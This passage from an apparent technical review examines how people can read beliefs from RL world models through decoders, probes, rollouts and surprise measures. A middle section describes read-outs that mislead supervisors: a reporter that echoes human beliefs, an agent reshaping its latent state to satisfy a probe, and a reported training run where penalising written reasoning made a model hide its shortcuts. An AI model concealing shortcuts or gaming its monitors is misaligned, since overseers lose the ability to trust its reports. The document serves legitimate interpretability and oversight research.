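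*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two world models with very different architectures, IRIS and DIAMOND, on *Breakout* and *Pong*. Linear probes, the simplest kind, could recover object positions and scores from the internal states of both, and more complex probes did only slightly better. Shifting those states in the directions the probes had found also changed the models' predictions. But almost everything that matters in these games is on the screen, so the results are better evidence that visible facts can be read from a model than that beliefs about hidden ones can.

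### Four windows into the model

People can inspect a Dreamer-style model's state through decoded images, explicit probabilities, imagined rollouts and a measure of surprise. All four use parts that the model needs for training.

When the decoder receives $h$ with a $z$ from the posterior, the image shows how the model represents the present scene, and when $z$ comes from the prior, it shows what the model predicted before the observation arrived. A user could check whether the driving system represents a pedestrian at the kerb, or what it had predicted instead. The cyclist behind the van is harder to check, because the decoder learned to reproduce camera images, in which the van hides the cyclist. To see a hidden object, the user needs a different decoder, like the one for Gregor and colleagues' maps, or a rollout that continues until the object reappears.

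The model also computes a probability for each code in $z$, but the codes have no names. Its forecast of whether the episode will continue is easier to use because it has a fixed meaning. For example, a user could check the probability it gives that a certain move will end the game. For other facts, the user can train a probe or count outcomes over many rollouts. In a particle model like DVRL, once a probe or decoder has identified which particles share a feature, the user can add up their weights.

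The user can choose the actions in an imagined rollout instead of leaving them to the policy. For example, they can ask what the driving system predicts will happen if it brakes now or if it changes lanes. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar exchange inside many agents, where the policy sends the world model several candidate actions. Recurrent state-space models return predicted rewards and models that generate video return predicted observations, but a person can ask for both kinds of prediction.

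Surprise is the KL divergence between posterior and prior at a single step, the same quantity that training penalises. A user can check it to see whether the model had given a low probability to what just happened. For a Tiger agent whose $z$ records each growl with certainty, the surprise is the negative log of the probability that the prior gave to that growl.

| Growls so far | Forecast of a growl from the left | Surprise at a growl from the left (nats) | Surprise at a growl from the right (nats) |
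|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Left | 0.745 | 0.29 | 1.37 |
| Left, left | 0.83 | 0.19 | 1.77 |
| Left, left, left | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.87 |

After two growls from the left, even a perfect model's surprise will be 1.77 about one time in six. A user therefore needs a standard for how much surprise is too much.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, derive one from the model itself. They run DreamerV2 a second time with an empty memory, $h_0$, and raise an alarm when this inequality fails:

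$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big) \le \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,q(z_t \mid h_0, o_t)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the surprise. The right-hand side measures how much closer the model gets to its full posterior when it is given the image without any memory. In familiar surroundings the surprise is small and the right-hand side is large, so the inequality holds, and no one has to choose a threshold.

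In unchanged environments, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 1%. When Zollicoffer and colleagues made the cars in the Atari game *Freeway* invisible, it raised an alarm almost at once. But when they changed the damping of a four-legged robot, the method's surprise score distinguished changed conditions from normal ones only about as well as chance.

Surprise also shows only that a forecast failed, so the user can't tell from it whether the world has changed or the agent has reached a place it never explored. In one test, the agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had hardly ever seen the back of it. The method flagged that view as a change in the world, and only 49% of its judgements were correct. Training from both sides of the map raised accuracy to 91%.

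### Models that do not reconstruct images

One objection is that many newer world models produce no images for people to inspect. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, encode each observation as a vector, called an embedding, and learn to predict the embedding of the next observation. Oh describes this as learning the structure of the world without generating any images. An advantage is that the model doesn't need to use capacity on details such as the texture of a wall.

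A world model trained without reconstruction can still give users other information about the agent's beliefs. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) removed the reconstruction loss from DreamerV3 and trained the memory to predict the embedding of the next image instead. Their agent scored 16.2% on Crafter, a simplified version of *Minecraft*, about the same as DreamerV3's 14.5%. With neither reconstruction nor embedding prediction, it scored 3.2%. Dreamer-CDP keeps the prior, the posterior and the predictors of reward and continuation, so a user still has its probabilities, latent-space rollouts and measure of surprise. Hauri and Zenke trained a separate decoder to produce pictures, and it had no effect on the world model.

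Researchers who work with JEPAs do much the same. *LePlanner* (2026) uses a separate decoder to show what a controller imagined, and calls it "strictly diagnostic" because no action depends on it. To read specific facts, researchers use probes instead of a decoder. *H-JEPA* (2026) uses them to read the position and orientation of a block and the velocity of the agent pushing it. Probes require recordings with the true values, and someone has to decide beforehand which facts to look for.

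When a decoder is fitted after the model is trained, a blurred picture may be due to either the state or the decoder. In *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), a model was trained on a moving triangle, and its actions controlled the triangle's position but not its orientation. The decoder drew a blurred blob in the right place. When the actions also controlled orientation, it drew a sharp triangle, so the earlier blur showed that the state had left orientation out. *LePlanner*, by contrast, warns that one of its two decoders is good enough to locate objects, but not good enough for its blur to count as evidence about the model.

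*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) offers a way to separate some of these errors. It fits a decoder to encodings of real observations, freezes the decoder, and applies it to both the real next state and the predicted one. If only the predicted state decodes badly, the error arises in the prediction step.

A JEPA has no prior and posterior to compare, so *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) measures surprise as the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), surprise calculated from prediction error rose consistently when objects jumped to random places. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) compared prediction error with the KL measure in a model that had both, and found only slight differences.

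Explicit probabilities are harder to replace. An ordinary JEPA predicts a single vector even when several futures are possible, and Radha and Goktas (2026) argue in *UWM-JEPA* that such a vector has no internal structure for carrying a belief through a series of predicted steps. They replace it with a density matrix, which comes from quantum physics and can represent a weighted mixture of possibilities. Their model and an ordinary JEPA encoded the past equally well, but after three predicted steps without observations, a probe's score ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) fell by 0.07 for their model and by 0.68 for the ordinary one. Both models did badly beyond ten steps.

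Radha and Goktas also found that, with the usual JEPA training, their model learned to ignore actions almost entirely, because it could match the recorded futures without them. A user who compared braking with changing lanes would therefore see nearly the same predicted future for both. Training on simulated alternatives fixed this, but it required access to the simulator's true state.

Finally, reconstruction may affect both what the latent state holds and how easily people can see it. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a robot's policy improved less when its world model had no decoder during training. The paper contrasts this with *LeWorldModel*, where planning improved without a decoder, and suggests that planners benefit from compact states while policies may need richer information about objects. If so, the world model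 that works best for planning may hold less of the information people would want to ask about.

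## The case that a readable belief can mislead a supervisor

A supervisor can draw the wrong conclusion from a latent state even when it holds everything they want to know and a probe or decoder displays it clearly. They may misunderstand what a number stands for, assume that the policy uses it, or infer a goal from a belief. Training may also have favoured answers that people like over true ones.

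### The same state in different coordinates

Suppose two agents have learned the Tiger task equally well. One stores the number of left growls minus the number of right growls, along with the total number of growls. The other stores the left and right counts separately.

| Growls heard | First agent: lead, total | Second agent: lefts, rights | Belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
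| Left, left | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 0.97 |
| Left, right | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| Left, right, left, right | 0, 4 | 2, 2 | 0.50 |

Each pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so the agents have the same information and can act identically. But a supervisor who has learned from the first agent that a 2 in the first position means "97% sure" will misread the second agent after four growls.

The training objective cannot tell such agents apart. Let $z_t$ stand for the whole latent state, as in the derivation of the ELBO, and let $r$ be any smooth invertible function. Replace every $z_t$ with $\tilde z_t = r(z_t)$, and let the decoder and the policy undo the change before they do anything else:

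$$\tilde p(o_t \mid \tilde z_t) = p\big(o_t \mid r^{-1}(\tilde z_t)\big), \qquad \tilde \pi(a_t \mid \tilde z_t) = \pi\big(a_t \mid r^{-1}(\tilde z_t)\big)$$

The reconstruction term stays the same, and so does the probability of every action. The new prior and posterior are the old ones expressed in the new coordinates. Both densities gain the same factor $J(\tilde z_t)$, which accounts for how much $r$ stretches or squeezes the space around each point, and this factor cancels in the KL term:

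$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q \,\|\, \tilde p) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde q}\!\left[\log \frac{q\big(r^{-1}(\tilde z_t) \mid \cdot\big)\, J(\tilde z_t)}{p\big(r^{-1}(\tilde z_t) \mid \cdot\big)\, J(\tilde z_t)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The dots stand for the earlier state, the action and, in $q$, the observation. The ELBO is therefore unchanged. In an RSSM, we can also apply a separate invertible map, $\tilde h = s(h)$, to the memory $h$ if we change the update network to $\tilde f(\tilde h, \tilde z, a) = s\big(f(s^{-1}(\tilde h), r^{-1}(\tilde z), a)\big)$.

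All this assumes that the networks are flexible enough to undo the change. A decoder or policy can easily undo a linear mixture, because its first layer already multiplies the inputs by a weight matrix. A network of limited size may be unable to undo more complicated changes, so training may favour some coordinates over others.

The family of distributions that the designers allow for the posterior also narrows the choice. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) studies this in variational autoencoders, which encode single observations and have no memory or actions. Like many of those autoencoders, PlaNet has an encoder that outputs Gaussians without correlations between dimensions. Suppose the exact posterior has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 0.8 and 0.2. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both variances are 0.5 and the correlation is 0.6. The encoder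 cannot represent that correlation, and the best uncorrelated Gaussian gives an ELBO 0.22 nats lower than before the rotation.

Kumar and Poole show that a standard Gaussian prior, combined with posterior variances that all differ, rules out rotations that mix the dimensions. As the ELBO rose in their experiments with two hidden variables, separate training runs approached the same axes, apart from order and sign. They add that this is consistent with the finding that real training runs often reach different solutions from different random seeds, since those runs may stop short of the best ELBO.

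DreamerV3's categorical codes rule out rotations of $z$ too, but they can still be relabelled. A variable that records "growl on the left", "growl on the right" or "no growl" has six possible labellings. All six give the same loss, because even the 1% uniform mixture adds the same probability to every code. These restrictions do not directly apply to $h$, because it has no posterior of its own.

Several theoretical papers set out conditions under which training recovers the true hidden variables more closely:

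- *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) often recovers them up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.
- *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a way of training JEPAs and recovers the state up to a linear transformation, which may mix all the variables together.
- *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) recovers both the state and its average response to actions up to a rotation or reflection, provided the recorded actions vary enough in each state.
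- *DSReg* (2026) separates the individual variables, leaving only their order and signs unknown.

The last result comes closest to what a supervisor needs, but a supervisor still would not know which variable concerned the tiger, or whether a positive value meant left or right. Someone has to label the variables by comparing them with known facts.

People who favour learned states can reply that a supervisor does not need to read the raw coordinates. If a probe $g$ gives a probability of 0.97 from $z$, the probe $\tilde g(\tilde z) = g(r^{-1}(\tilde z))$ gives 0.97 from the transformed state. The frequencies of events in imagined rollouts and the KL measure of surprise also stay the same. The probability of a named fact therefore has a meaning that the individual coordinates lack.

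This reply is sound if the probe can undo the transformation. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes a test in which an invertible nonlinear function scrambled the true state of CartPole, a task where a cart swings a pole upright. Linear probes did poorly, but nonlinear probes recovered the state perfectly. A linear probe can therefore fail when the information is present but encoded nonlinearly. A probe fitted to one training run may also give nonsense on another, because the two runs may encode the same state differently.

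Some JEPAs measure surprise as the squared distance between embeddings, which is less reliable because it depends on how each coordinate is scaled. Stretching one coordinate tenfold makes its errors count a hundred times as much. Rotations don't change distances, so the measure is still reliable if the embedding is fully determined except for a rotation.

### Information that the policy may not use

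Even if a probe correctly shows that the agent's state encodes the tiger as being on the left, the policy may be acting on something else. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) point out in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* that an ordinary decoder lies off the causal path from the agent's observations to its actions. It can show that the state contains information, but not that the information affects behaviour.

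A reported belief can have two kinds of faithfulness. Correlational faithfulness is how consistent the agent's behaviour is with the belief that the decoder reports. Causal faithfulness is how consistent the behaviour would become with a different belief if someone replaced the reported belief with that one.

Roy and colleagues measure both kinds of faithfulness in a task where an agent must find a duck with a particular tag in one of four rooms. For correlational faithfulness, they record the probability that the decoder had given to the duck being in the room the agent enters next. This tests whether the agent acts on the reported belief, so the duck's actual location doesn't matter. For causal faithfulness, they insert a report that the duck is in a randomly chosen room and count how often the agent goes there.

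The first measure can be high even for the Tiger agent that ignores its belief. This agent always listens twice and then opens the door opposite the latest growl. On average, an accurate display shows a 0.85 probability that the tiger is behind the door the agent avoids, well above the 0.50 expected by chance.

For this agent, the average always equals the accuracy of listening. If listening were 99% accurate, the display would seem to explain the agent's choices almost perfectly. If the agent then moved somewhere noisier, where listening was only 65% accurate, the average would drop to 0.65. A supervisor who had studied the agent only in the quiet setting would have little warning of this. Roy and colleagues consider causal tests especially useful in conditions unlike those of training, where an agent's past record is a weaker guide.

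But causal faithfulness is a demanding standard that an ordinary probe cannot meet. Changing the displayed number from 0.97 to 0.03 has no effect on an agent that does not take the number as input, even if the agent chooses its actions by the correct belief. Researchers can test whether the policy uses the information behind the display only by changing the latent state. To make the displayed belief causally faithful, designers have to connect it to the agent's later decisions, and Roy and colleagues train agents to use it there.

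An agent's success can also depend little on its imagined rollouts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied TD-MPC2, an agent that learns latent dynamics without reconstructing images. They removed the networks that predict reward, estimate value and choose actions, and planned using the frozen dynamics alone. In the pendulum and CartPole tasks with camera images, where the dynamics forecast poorly, the reward fell sharply because the removed networks had been compensating for the bad forecasts. A supervisor who watched only the rollouts of such an agent might expect it to fail when it was about to succeed.

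A supervisor who relies on probes of the present state can miss errors in an agent's predictions. In one test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state of CartPole but added noise to its predictions of what would happen next. Probes still recovered the present state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell.

DreamerV3's policy depends on its learned state as a whole, but it may disregard the one fact that a probe picks out. Defenders of learned states can point out that the policy has no source of information other than $h$ and $z$, so if it responds to the tiger's likely position at all, it must do so through the state that the probe reads. Roy and colleagues accept a version of this point. They describe a network's internal states as faithful, because its output depends on them, but not as expressed in terms that people understand.

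If an agent's displayed beliefs correlate strongly with its actions, they can help a supervisor predict what it will do in familiar conditions, even if the beliefs do not cause the actions. But a supervisor who wants to correct the agent by changing its beliefs needs those beliefs to cause its actions.

### One action, three explanations

Suppose a Tiger agent has one action left and its display shows a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. The agent opens the right-hand door, although the expected payoff is −6.5, compared with −1 for listening. This choice has at least three possible explanations.

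| Explanation | Belief the agent acts on | Penalty it acts on | Expected payoff of opening under that belief and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | 0.85 | −20 | +5.5 |
| Wrong display | 0.97 | −100 | +6.7 |
| Poor policy | 0.85 | −100 | −6.5 |

The agent may count meeting the tiger as only −20, perhaps because its designers capped large penalties during training. Opening the door then has an expected payoff of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 20 = 5.5$, so it is the right choice by that standard. Any penalty smaller than about 63 would make opening better than listening.

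The display may instead lag behind the agent's belief. A probe that reads only $h$ misses the latest growl, so after two growls on the left it would show 0.85, while $h$ and $z$ together would imply 0.97.

In the remaining case, the belief and the penalty are both correct, but the policy chooses badly. It may have had too little training or sampled an unlikely action.

The displayed belief alone cannot tell the supervisor whether to change the reward, improve the probe or train the policy for longer.

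An agent's patience also affects when it opens the door. With two actions left and a penalty of −20, listening first would earn an average total of 5.5, compared with 4.5 for opening the door at once. But an agent that discounted rewards by more than about 14% per step would still open it immediately. To explain why an agent opened the door early, the supervisor may therefore need to know how much it values later rewards as well as how much it dislikes the tiger.

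A record of many choices would help the supervisor tell a smaller penalty from a lagging display. Whenever the display showed 0.85 and one action remained, an agent with the smaller penalty would open the door. If the display instead lagged by one growl, the latest growl would sometimes have been on the right, returning the agent's actual belief to 0.50, and the agent would listen. It would therefore open the door on only about three in four of these occasions.

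Dreamer-style world models also allow a more direct check, because they predict rewards. The supervisor can first test the displayed belief by counting rollouts in which the agent opens the right-hand door. The tiger should appear in about 15 out of 100 if the belief is 0.85, but in only 3 if it is really 0.97. The supervisor can then read the predicted penalty from the rollouts in which the tiger appears. DreamerV3's policy learns from these predictions, so a value near −20 would suggest that the reward is the cause. If the model predicts −100 and the displayed belief is right, the policy is the most likely cause.

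This reply works only if the world model predicts rewards accurately enough, and some models are trained without rewards. Even an accurate prediction shows only what the policy was trained to pursue, but the policy may have learned a habit that earned reward in training and doesn't always earn it elsewhere. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might also have to include the agent's goals, plans and model of the world.

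### When people's answers train the read-out

A read-out can also mislead because of how it was trained. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its model predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly.

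Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so a decoder that predicted the camera image perfectly would give no warning. But the model may need to represent the tampering to predict the image correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how people could get the model to report the tampering.

The obvious approach is to train a second output, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the training answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases they cannot judge.

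Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that such training might produce. A direct translator translates what the predictive model represents into human terms. For example, if the model represents what is at each point in space, the translator would find the diamond among those points and describe its location as a person would, such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

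The two reporters give the same answers whenever people are right about what happened, so if all the training cases are like that, they have the same training loss. If people make mistakes in some of the training answers, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

A small change to the Tiger task can show the difference between the two reporters. Suppose the agent hears every growl, but the supervisor who labels its beliefs hears only the loud ones. In training, all growls are loud, so both reporters give the same answers. Later, the agent hears a loud growl on the left and a faint one on the right. A direct translator reports a 0.50 probability that the tiger is on the left. A human simulator reports 0.85, which is what the supervisor would believe after missing the faint growl. The supervisor would find this answer convincing because it agrees with everything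 they heard.

A reporter's answers can depend on the latent state without revealing what that state represents. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers are sensitive to the state. A reporter could satisfy this requirement by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video.

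This argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and that translating could plausibly be the more natural way to answer. Many probes of world models also avoid the problem, because researchers train them on true values from a simulator instead of people's judgements. In the altered Tiger task, a probe trained on the tiger's true side in episodes with faint growls would do worse if it copied people's beliefs. The problem remains for facts that neither people nor instruments can record reliably, and these may be the facts a supervisor most needs.

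### Training pressure on read-outs

Using a read-out to train the agent creates a separate risk. Suppose designers penalise a Tiger agent for opening a door while a fixed probe shows a belief below 0.90. They intend the agent to listen again, but it can also avoid the penalty if training shifts the coordinates of the latent state so that the same probe shows 0.97 after a single growl. The decoder and policy can adjust to the shift, so the agent may still open doors on as little evidence as before.

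A related result comes from language models, which often write out their reasoning before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

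*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, so the model did not stop taking them. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline in disclosure.

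The run was small and was not part of any production model. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had become less informative but not useless. The comparison with world models is only an analogy, because a language model generates the words of its reasoning, whereas a separate probe calculates an answer from a latent state. In both cases, training can reduce a penalty by changing what people see.

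Researchers can avoid training an agent to produce read-outs that please its supervisor by keeping those read-outs out of the training signal. They can train a probe or decoder without letting its errors change the agent, as Hauri and Zenke did with the decoder they added to Dreamer-CDP. DreamerV3's own decoder does influence the latent state, but it is trained to match camera images, not a supervisor's preferences. It can still mislead the supervisor if the camera shows the wrong thing.

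This rule has a drawback, because a useful monitor is also a tempting source of training rewards. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for detecting cheating than watching only its actions and outputs. It also found that adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents under light optimisation. Developers might therefore see real improvements before they noticed any loss of information.

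The rule must also cover more than the training loss. If the SmartVault chooses plans by a fixed reporter's answers, its search can find plans that get favourable but wrong answers. Developers can create a similar effect by choosing which agents to keep. Suppose 20 of 100 trained agents have a dangerous fault and a display reveals it in 15 of them. Discarding those 15 leaves 85 agents, of which 5 are faulty. The group is safer than before, but the same display cannot reveal any of the remaining faults. To find them, the developers need a test that played no part in the selection.

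A read-out may describe reasoning that reward has distorted, even if no one rewards the read-out itself. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule brings an extra reward of 10 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 50, the agent gains 5 on average. Baum argues that reward can similarly favour motivated reasoning, even when it does not directly evaluate that reasoning.

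Something similar could happen in an agent such as DVRL, which trains its latent state on reward as well as prediction. Training might favour a state that overstates the evidence for a high-reward action. An accurate probe would then show the supervisor what the agent believes, but the supervisor would have to compare that belief with the true state to find the error.

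## The case for building meaning into the belief state

Designers can decide at the start what the belief state should express, rather than training an agent and then looking for its beliefs. They choose the concepts, such as which side the tiger is on or whether a cyclist is behind the van, and train or construct the agent to state its beliefs in those terms. A supervisor then knows what each part of the state is supposed to mean. The agent may not act on these beliefs, however, and the main methods differ most in how strongly they make its behaviour depend on them.

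### Naming the variables

One approach reserves some of a world model's variables for quantities that already have names, such as position and speed. Exact measurements are often unavailable outside a simulator, but sensors such as GPS and radar can give a range of possible values. In *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) used such ranges to train world models for CartPole, a spacecraft-landing game called Lunar Lander, and Donkey Car, a platform for small self-driving racing cars.

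The version they recommend learns in three stages:

1. A network learns to compress camera images and reconstruct them. The researchers then freeze its encoder.
2. A second encoder learns to turn each compressed image into a short list of named quantities. Its target is the average of 50 random values from the range that accompanies the image.
3. Equations of motion carry the list forward in time. The researchers supply the form of the equations, and training estimates the constants in them, such as the mass of CartPole's pole.

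In these experiments, the loosest label for a position that can vary over 10 metres is a range one metre wide. The centre of that range may be up to half a metre from the true position, but the errors are equally likely in both directions, so they tend to cancel over many images. A sensor that always read 30 centimetres too far would do more harm, because the model would learn the same error.

Over 30 predicted steps, these models forecast the named quantities more accurately than ordinary sequence networks did. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, they also recovered the physical constants with small errors. But a separate controller, which Mao and colleagues had trained beforehand and frozen, chose actions from images rather than from the named quantities. A supervisor who corrected the cart's position in the readable state would therefore change the model's forecast but not the cart's next move.

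### Making an agent rely on its own report

Causal Self-Talk, or CST, trains an agent to use the beliefs it reports. Roy and colleagues developed it on a model-free agent, which learns a policy directly from reward and has a recurrent memory but no world model. Their experiments therefore don't show how well it would work on an agent with a world model, such as DreamerV3.

The duck-finding task, DaxDucks, takes place in a simulated 3D building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. The ducks look identical, but each has a different tag: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". A trial begins in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." The agent can read a tag only by entering the room and facing the duck. The trial ends when the agent bumps into any duck, and it earns a reward if the tag matches the instruction. The ducks usually keep their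 tags for the next trial, but one time in ten the game shuffles them. An agent that remembers the tags can usually go straight to the right room, but it must also notice when its belief is out of date.

A decoder turns the agent's memory into a report in known terms. One version names a room for each of the four tags. The other produces a sentence about the tag in the instruction, of the form "The gavagai is in the red room." Roy and colleagues trained both versions on the true locations.

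An ordinary decoder's output has no effect on the agent, so the obvious remedy is to feed it back in as an input:

$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t,\, o_{t+1},\, u_t)$$

Here $m$ is the memory, $o$ the observation, $u$ the report and $f$ the network that updates the memory. Giving the report to $f$ raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. The network already receives the memory that the report came from, so the report adds almost no information and training does little to make the network use it.

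CST makes the report informative by combining it with an older memory from the same episode:

$$\tilde m_{t+1} = f(m_{t'},\, o_{t+1},\, u_t), \qquad t' < t$$

In the experiments $t'$ was always 0, so a reset erased everything the agent had learned since the episode began. After a reset, a Tiger agent that had heard two growls from the left would have only its own report that the tiger was on the left, and it would have to act on that report to do well.

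Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to do so:

- **CST-RL**, for reinforcement learning, resets the memory during live play, with a probability of 3% at each step. The agent learns to earn as much reward as it can afterwards.
- **CST-MR**, for memory reconstruction, simulates resets on recorded play. It penalises the squared distance between $\tilde m_{t+1}$ and the memory the agent would have had without the reset.
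- **CST-PD**, for policy distillation, also uses recorded play. It penalises the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities with and without the reset, summed over the steps that follow.

In the test of causal faithfulness, an agent that ignored the inserted report would still go to the room the report named about a quarter of the time. When the reports covered all four tags, all three variants scored far above the decoder with feedback, and CST-RL scored highest. Sentences about a single tag gave weaker results overall. CST-RL still produced a large gain and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either had little effect or disrupted the agent's learning.

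Reports can also serve as instructions. Roy and colleagues shuffled the tags before every trial, which made the agent's own memory useless, and inserted reports with the true locations. Agents trained with CST could use these reports to find the right duck, and CST-RL agents did so best. A supervisor who knew the ducks had moved could therefore correct the agent in the same terms it uses to report its beliefs.

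Roy and colleagues caution that CST-RL may have succeeded because a true report in DaxDucks is also the most useful one for earning reward. In tasks where a false report would earn more reward, CST-RL could favour the false one. CST-PD carries less of this risk because it trains the agent to act as it would have acted anyway.

In practice, a supervisor who wants to insert a belief must also erase the agent's memory, because training always reset the memory to the start of the episode. This does little harm in DaxDucks, where the report can hold everything that matters. But a driving system would lose its memory of the speed limit and the pedestrian it had just passed, unless the report included them. Roy and colleagues suggest going back to a more recent memory instead, but they did not test this.

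The report also loses the agent's degree of confidence. The decoder gives a probability for each room, which a person can read, but the agent receives only one room per tag, drawn at random from those probabilities. Suppose a Tiger agent works this way and has heard one growl from the left. A person sees a 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left, while the agent receives "left" 85% of the time and "right" otherwise. The word it receives matches the tiger's true side with a probability of only $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$.

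### Making every prediction pass through text

A CST agent keeps its ordinary memory whenever no reset occurs, so information can reach the policy without appearing in the report. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, remove this kind of side route from a world model. Their latent state is a list of facts in a simple code, such as `at(P, kitchen)` for "the player is in the kitchen". One language model does three jobs in turn:

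1. It reads the history of observations and actions and writes the current state.
2. From that state and an action, without the history, it writes the next state.
3. From the next state and the action, it writes what the player will see.

With $H_t$ for the history and $s_t$ for the text, the forecast is

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_t,\, s_{t+1}} p(s_t \mid H_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

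Only the first factor contains the history, so a fact that the model leaves out of the text cannot affect the forecast. Gao and colleagues call this strict mediation. In a "leaky" model, the later steps can also read the history, so the model could write the same meaningless word every time and still predict perfectly. DreamerV3 already has strict mediation, with vectors instead of text, but Gao and colleagues class Dreamer 4 as leaky because its predictions also use earlier latent states.

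Text makes training harder because the ELBO is usually optimised by passing small corrections back through continuous numbers, and words can't be changed by small amounts. Gao and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. For each recorded step, the model writes four versions of the current state, four next states from each of those, and four observations from each next state, giving 64 predicted observations. Each predicted observation is scored by how well its facts match those in the real one. Each state receives the average score of the observations that followed from it, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

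The main tests used TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, here set to produce cooking games with up to twelve rooms. Gao and colleagues compared each written state with the facts that the game engine needs to describe the next scene. The score, F1, is 1 when the two lists match exactly, and both missing and surplus facts lower it. These are the results for a language model with 4 billion parameters:

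| Steps ahead | State F1, strict | State F1, leaky | Observation F1, strict | Observation F1, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.305 | 0.290 | 0.729 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.201 | 0.608 | 0.549 |
| 9 | 0.210 | 0.106 | 0.570 | 0.433 |

Strict mediation nearly doubles the state score at nine steps, to 0.210. That is still low, partly because the measure counts a true fact as surplus if it matters only for a later scene. The clearest comparison uses the most complex scenes and a model with 32 billion parameters. The strict and leaky versions predicted the next observation about equally well (0.706 and 0.693), but their written states scored 0.531 and 0.425. The leaky model could make up for its poorer text by reading the history.

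Gao and colleagues also argue that if a strict model predicts perfectly, its text must contain everything in the history that bears on the next observation. If two histories led to the same text but needed different forecasts, the model would get at least one of them wrong. This argument holds when each history leads to a single text, but not when the model samples its text. Suppose a Tiger model has heard one growl from the left. It writes "tiger on the left" 85% of the time and "tiger on the right" otherwise, and the later steps treat whichever it wrote as certain. Averaged over both texts, its forecast of another growl from the left is $0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$, which is exactly right. But a person who reads either text sees no sign of doubt. Gao and colleagues prove another bound, based on the error of the forecast from each individual text. That bound rules this case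 out, and the model did not sample in their tests.

The fact lists in these experiments can't express a probability such as 85%. The prompt limits the model to facts it has seen or can confidently infer, so a Tiger model would have to leave the tiger out or place it firmly on one side. Other formats could include probabilities, since strict mediation works with any text. Gao and colleagues tested only predictions, and no agent used the texts to choose its actions.

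### Blocking actions that are not known to be safe

Belief and action are most tightly linked when the policy's only input is the readable beliefs. *A Simple Integration of Epistemic Logic and Reinforcement Learning* (Engesser, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, built for a version of the Wumpus World, a classic exercise in logical reasoning. The agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some squares contain hidden monsters called wumpuses. The agent dies if it enters one of these squares, but it can smell a wumpus from any adjacent square.

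The agent's state is a belief base, a list of explicit beliefs such as "I am in this square" and "there is no smell here". The designers add general rules, including the number of wumpuses and the fact that every square next to one smells. A program combines this list with the rules to deduce further facts, which Engesser and colleagues call implicit beliefs. The agent learns how much reward to expect from each action given each belief base.

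A filter called a shield then removes every move that the agent cannot prove safe. With $B$ for the explicit beliefs and $\chi$ for the rules, it allows a move only if

$$B \wedge \chi \models \neg\,\text{wumpus}(\text{target square})$$

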